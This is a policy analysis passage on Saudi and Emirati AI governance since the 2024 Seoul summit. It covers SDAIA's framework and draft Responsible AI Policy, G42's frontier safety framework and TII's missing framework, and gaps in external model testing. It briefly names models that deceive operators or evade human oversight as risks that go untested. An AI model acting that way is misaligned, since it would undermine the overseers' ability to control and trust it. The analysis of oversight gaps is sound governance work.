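SDAIA's framework is a start on the first Seoul undertaking, which concerns frameworks for managing frontier AI risk, but it is weak where the risks are severe. Voluntary frameworks can count, and SDAIA's covers large language models and addresses the people who build them. But it treats general-purpose models as one kind of system among several, alongside image analysis and prediction tools, and it contains no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models.

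### The draft policy and the state of the law

The draft Responsible AI Policy, on which SDAIA consulted from 3 April to 3 May 2026, would go much further. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026), SDAIA would sort AI systems into four tiers, from minimal risk to critical risk, and publish a register of them. Nobody could release a critical-risk system. Developers of high-risk systems would have to send SDAIA safety reports and technical safety test results, and wait for it to accredit them before release. SDAIA could also suspend systems in the top two tiers and take action against providers that did not comply. The rules would first bind large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors.

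Developers' other duties would include watermarking all AI outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), by the consultancy Access Partnership, also lists registration for certain applications, audits of high-risk systems, and a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for testing and certification.

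The main change from the July framework is that SDAIA could refuse to approve a system's launch under the draft policy. The framework lets a company score its own system and approve the launch itself.

How much this would matter for frontier AI depends on whether the tiers cover models or only applications. Access Partnership describes the draft as a way to identify and manage "higher-risk AI uses", but the same general-purpose model might help a pupil with homework and a hacker with an attack. If SDAIA classified only finished applications, the powerful models they run on could escape classification. Classifying models as well would give the kingdom a licensing system for frontier AI, which is more than the ministers agreed to in Seoul.

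None of this was in force by early September. The entry for the policy in the OECD's database of AI initiatives, OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), dated 8 September, classes it as binding and gives its status as "Proposed or under development". (The entry also credits the policy with early outcomes, including greater awareness of AI governance, which is generous for something that hadn't started.)

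Saudi Arabia has no AI statute either, and the government has not announced a legislative process for one, according to CMS. CMS's undated survey leaves out the draft policy, but the two accounts are compatible because a regulator can issue binding rules without a new statute. The one bill with "AI" in its name, the draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025, would instead let foreign entities keep data in the kingdom under their own countries' laws, in "data embassies". SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, called in Seoul for strong legal frameworks. More than two years later, the rules closest to that description were still a draft.

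### Saudi-built models and who tests them

The second undertaking, on external evaluation, applies only to models that a country's own developers build and that could pose severe risks. Saudi Arabia's developers include SDAIA, which developed ALLaM, and Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, according to *Saudi AI strategy* on the anonymous website vision2030.pages.dev.

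Building a language model isn't enough to make the second undertaking apply. A modest model that writes good Arabic may be very useful without telling a would-be poisoner anything they couldn't already find out. It is not established whether ALLaM or any Humain model could pose a severe risk, or who, if anyone, has tested them from outside. There is therefore not enough evidence to judge whether Saudi Arabia has met the undertaking. To show that it had ignored it, one would need evidence of a dangerous model that the government had left untested.

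The draft policy would help with external evaluation, but less than it first appears. If a developer runs its own tests and sends the results to SDAIA, that is not an external evaluation unless SDAIA repeats the tests or has someone else do so. The audits and the sandbox could provide one. But SDAIA's tests of a model it developed itself would not be external, so the kingdom would need another tester for that model.

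### ICAIRE and the search for a safety institute

The third undertaking is to cooperate through a safety institute "or other relevant institutions". CMS's list of the bodies that oversee AI in the kingdom includes no safety institute. This is weak evidence that the kingdom lacks one, because the list covers regulators and could easily omit a research body. SDAIA is the obvious candidate for a "relevant institution". If the government adopted the draft policy, SDAIA would review safety tests and coordinate with international bodies, which is much of a safety institute's work.

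The other candidate is ICAIRE, the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, a UNESCO-sponsored centre in Riyadh. The Saudi cabinet approved its statute on 4 August 2026, giving it a legal and regulatory framework, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). Alghamdi said then that SDAIA was working closely with ICAIRE on its development objectives. The centre's name indicates that it works on research and ethics, but it is not established whether it also tests models. This matters because a centre can do excellent work on fairness or consent without checking whether a model will deceive its operators.

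ICAIRE's link to UNESCO gives Saudi Arabia a standing channel for international work on AI. The fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which SDAIA hosted with UNESCO in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026, also provided a channel (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026)). But hosting a conference does not fulfil the plan made by ministers in Seoul to exchange test methods and data, and no forum decision on testing is confirmed. Saudi Arabia has institutions that could carry out the third undertaking, but no such exchange is documented, and it is unclear whether the country is a member of the international testing network.

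### Is ethics work safety work?

Saudi officials would probably find this measure too narrow. At the Riyadh forum, Alghamdi warned that AI could become dangerous if people hand important decisions to it without enough supervision. He said the aim was for governance to keep pace with innovation and preserve the human role, without slowing innovation (Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تحذر من مخاطر تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي دون حوكمة* (2026)). SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, said the kingdom had moved beyond adopting AI and now helped develop the rules for it. He noted that it began work on its AI ethics principles in 2021 and issued them in 2022, well before the first AI safety summit (Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026)).

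Abdulrahman Al-Habib, a senior adviser on AI governance at SDAIA, said that humans are more dangerous than AI. He argued that governance and responsible use are what matter, because people build these systems and choose how to use them. He said that Saudi Arabia had developed more than 12 governance tools, including one that sets out the nature, severity and likelihood of AI risks (Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026)).

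There are good reasons for this approach. Most of the harm that AI does in a Saudi hospital or ministry in a given year will probably come from bad data, careless use and misplaced trust, and the July framework addresses all three. A country that mostly uses foreign companies' models also has more control over how its own institutions use them than over how those companies train them.

Most of the criticism comes from lawyers who are not hostile to the Saudi approach. Gowling WLG praises the framework as a practical guide but makes clear that it sets no rules for testing models. CMS calls SDAIA's guidelines the core of AI governance in the kingdom but says they are non-binding. A developer could therefore follow all of the Saudi guidelines, or none of them, without an outsider checking what its model can do.

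Al-Habib's argument also omits a concern that his government endorsed in Seoul. The ministers worried about people misusing AI, but also about models evading human oversight, which can be dangerous even if no user has bad intentions. Rules about responsible use can't reveal whether a model has such tendencies before release. That requires testing, and the draft Responsible AI Policy is the only one of these Saudi documents that would require a developer to submit the results.

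## The UAE's AI authorities, rules and developers since Seoul, 2024 to 2026

The most detailed Emirati document on frontier risk is the safety framework that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, published in February 2025. It sets thresholds for biological and cyber risks and describes safeguards for any model that crosses them. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, had both promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but TII had not done so by the spring of 2026. The federal government merged its AI bodies into a single authority in June 2026, but the authority's announced work is mostly digital government and data.

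### From an AI office to a federal authority

At the time of the Seoul summit, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, and the federal AI Office were responsible for national AI policy. Abu Dhabi, where G42 and TII are based, also had its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which the emirate created in January 2024 to steer policy on research, infrastructure and investment. The council's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chaired G42, so a strict rule for local developers would have applied to his own company.

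In June 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. According to Ata, in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, Al Olama leads the authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet. The authority took over the work of the AI Office, the Emirates Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator.

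Most of the authority's tasks concern how the government itself works. It designs digital services, manages government data platforms and sets rules for the quality and sharing of public data. It also coordinates the adoption of "agentic" AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its most important task for frontier safety is developing legislation on AI and data, because it could use that role to draft a testing rule for advanced models.

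Ata mentions no testing of such models and no power to stop a release, but a news report of a launch may omit powers in the founding law. On this evidence, the authority is a digital government agency with a large say in AI law. It must also increase the AI sector's contribution to the economy, so it has the same conflict of interest as SDAIA in Saudi Arabia.

The authority could still serve as the "relevant institution" for the third Seoul undertaking, since it has a national mandate and a head who has dealt with foreign governments on AI for years. But it has not been confirmed that the authority has exchanged test methods or data with its counterparts abroad, or that any Emirati body is called an AI safety institute or does the work of one.

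### The charter and the rules that bind

The government issued its main statement of principle, the UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, in 2024. Its principles include safety, privacy, transparency and human oversight. These are close to the general principles in paragraph 1.1 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and a developer could agree with all of them without changing its practices. The charter sets no risk thresholds or penalties.

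Some Emirati rules bind AI developers, but they mainly concern personal data. The federal data protection law of 2021 covers companies that process such data, whether or not they use AI. Since 2023, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil law, has also regulated AI systems that process personal data. Both sets of rules could matter a great deal to someone refused a loan by a bank's algorithm, but like the Saudi data law, they may not cover a dangerous model that uses no personal data.

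The charter covers AI in general, so it is at best a start on the first Seoul undertaking, which concerns frameworks for managing frontier AI risk. It is unclear whether the UAE has adopted any binding rule aimed at the most capable models.

### What G42 and TII promised

TII and G42 both joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the company pledges from the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them among the original 16 signatories and quotes an executive from each. TII develops the Falcon family of language models, and G42's work includes the Arabic model Jais, so the UAE has models to which the second Seoul undertaking, on external evaluation, could apply.

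The signatories had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model.

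The companies promised less on outside testing. Their risk assessments should consider results from external evaluations "as appropriate". The companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by publishing a statement that none do.

Under the commitments, companies were also to seek input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and to share with those actors details that could not be made public. The UAE government could therefore have influenced G42's and TII's thresholds without passing a law, but it is not known whether it tried.

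G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February, four days before the deadline, and explicitly tied it to the Seoul commitments. TII did not publish one in time. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which in December 2025 still listed TII among six signatories without a framework. The spring 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) listed the same six. TII may have published one since.

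TII was not the only signatory that had failed to honour the pledge. Of the 20 firms that had signed by then, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had not. That number matches METR's list of signatories without a frontier safety framework if one adds IBM and Samsung, which published related documents that METR does not count as frameworks. The British government named two signatories, TII and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, in the opening lines of its announcement of the commitments, and both are on METR's list.

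The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. TII could argue that it had nothing to report because Falcon has never met that standard. This is a reasonable reading of the definition, but an awkward one for an institute that signed promises about "their frontier AI models and systems". G42 could have made the same argument, but it published anyway.

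### How G42's framework works

G42 wrote its framework with advice from METR and from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. It chose two risks to monitor at first. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, quote the framework at length, and the main provisions are these:

| | Biological threats | Offensive cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, or helps design new weapons that are much more damaging | The model automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage |
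| First tests | Public biology benchmarks; separate checks for models trained on DNA, proteins or chemicals | Public benchmarks of hacking skill |
| Deeper tests | Comparison with experts on questions about weapons; possibly safe laboratory trials with and without the model's help | Attempts to break into secured targets in a safe environment |
| If a model reaches the threshold | Level 2 safeguards on both deployment and security | The same |

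A model goes through up to three stages. G42 first compares the model's benchmark scores with those of other developers' models. If it scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have found to be clearly below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. Otherwise, G42 runs the first tests in the table. If those can't rule out a dangerous ability, it runs the deeper ones, using fine-tuning, careful prompting and software tools to bring out the model's full ability. It may also test a model in Arabic or Hindi if the model was built for that language, which is sensible because safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages.

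Suppose, using invented figures, that a new G42 model scores 50% on a biology benchmark, and that a foreign model that scored 60% has already proved harmless in careful testing. G42 would presume its own model is safe and not investigate further. If its model scored 70%, G42 would have to look further, but the framework doesn't say what score is alarming, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether 70% is enough to start the deeper tests.

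The shortcut saves a smaller developer a lot of work and will usually give the right answer. It is riskier for specialised models, because a system trained on protein data might do badly on a general biology quiz and still be good at designing something harmful. G42 seems aware of this, since it plans separate checks for such systems and admits that there is less research on how to evaluate them.

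At Level 2, G42 must filter prompts and answers in real time, release the model in phases, and protect its weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. The safeguards should be good enough that even a determined user can't reliably get advice on weapons. G42 must restrict the model's release if it can't achieve the deployment safeguards, and pause further development if it can't achieve the security safeguards. The promise to pause is the strongest in the framework and more specific than anything the ministers agreed to in Seoul.

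G42 has set objectives for a fourth level of safeguards but will define the measures only when its models need the third. It has set no threshold for models that evade human oversight, which the ministers covered in paragraph 1.4 of their statement, and lists "autonomous operation" only as a possible addition. It also has no threshold for chemical weapons, which the ministers named alongside biological ones, although its Level 2 safeguards are meant to block advice on them.

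### Audits are not tests

G42 promised more outside scrutiny than most companies. It committed to an annual external audit of its compliance with the framework, an annual external review of the framework itself, and annual transparency reports. An internal board of four senior staff, including the general counsel, oversees frontier models and receives evaluation reports on the most advanced ones at least every six months.

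But an auditor could confirm that the board met and the reports exist without testing any model. G42 will seek outside expert advice on the tests themselves only "as deemed appropriate". Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 90% for its use of external auditors and 0% for having third parties run or repeat its evaluations. Only the second would count as external evaluation under the Seoul text.

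G42's framework scored 24% overall, the third-highest result of the 12 in the study. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected because the study measured the frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The ranking deserves some caution because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, a conflict that the study discloses. The study also graded only what companies had written down, not whether they followed it.

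Some evidence suggests that G42 has followed through on its framework. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* has sections on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on a committee for frontier AI and sensitive uses. On its website, G42 also set out a three-phase plan for putting the framework into practice, with red teaming in the second half of the first year. If the plan started at publication, G42 should have finished the first two phases by February 2026. It is not established whether the annual external audits took place.

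G42 has also built its own testing platform, the X-Risks Leaderboard, which compares models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to Fast Company Middle East. It could contribute usefully to the shared evaluation methods that the ministers wanted. But G42's tests of its own models would not be external evaluations, even if the scores are public.

It is also not established who, apart from the developers, has tested the newest models from G42 or TII, or whether any of those models could pose a severe risk. The UAE's record on the second undertaking is therefore unsatisfactory. G42 took the possibility of severe risk seriously enough to write thresholds for it, but it made its promises on its own initiative, and there is no confirmed case of the Emirati government asking either developer for an outside test.

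Testing before release is especially important for TII. When it signed the commitments, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said it was committed to releasing its language models as open source. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back or watch how they use it. Open release lets any competent outside laboratory test the model without permission, but by then it is too late to stop the release. G42's summary of its framework mentions open-source release only at the lowest security level, for models with no significant risks.

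### American chips and the security of models

On 10 July 2026 the United States made it much easier for the UAE to buy the chips that train and run advanced models. The Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and its cloud business Core42, no longer need a licence for them (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters, 2026). The UAE is the first Arab country to gain this export status, known as A:5 (Ata, *Major US boost for UAE*). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and asked the commerce secretary to testify about national security risks (ChinaTechNews, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026), while Core42 argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). Approving companies limits who receives the chips, but it is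 unclear what conditions, if any, the rule sets for guarding the chips or the models trained on them. Like the San Francisco Declaration, such conditions would help to protect a model from theft but wouldn't show whether it is dangerous. The decision also makes testing more urgent, because a developer with more chips can build more capable models.

### How much should a smaller AI power do?

The Emirati case is based largely on the benefits of using AI well. Sheikh Mohammed said the new authority would help build a government that is "more efficient, flexible and proactive". This priority is defensible for much the same reasons as in Saudi Arabia, and the leading American laboratories are ahead of any Emirati developer.

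The companies also say that openness and safety are compatible. Aaraj said in Seoul that trustworthiness and safety had to remain central to the technology. G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, presented the commitments as protecting both the company's progress and the public. In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

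Critics mostly object that the companies leave too much to their own judgement. Stelling and colleagues found G42's thresholds imprecise and its promises to share test results weak, and they made similar complaints about much larger firms. They think such wording gives outsiders little basis for judging whether a company has kept its promises. They want numbers, and independent people with the access to check them.

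This criticism is fair, and it applies more strongly to the government than to G42. A company can be expected to leave itself some discretion, but the UAE government accepted a role in promoting outside tests when it endorsed the Seoul text. TII belongs to Abu Dhabi's government research council, so the emirate's leaders could, without a new law, ask it for a framework and for an outside test of the next Falcon model before its release.
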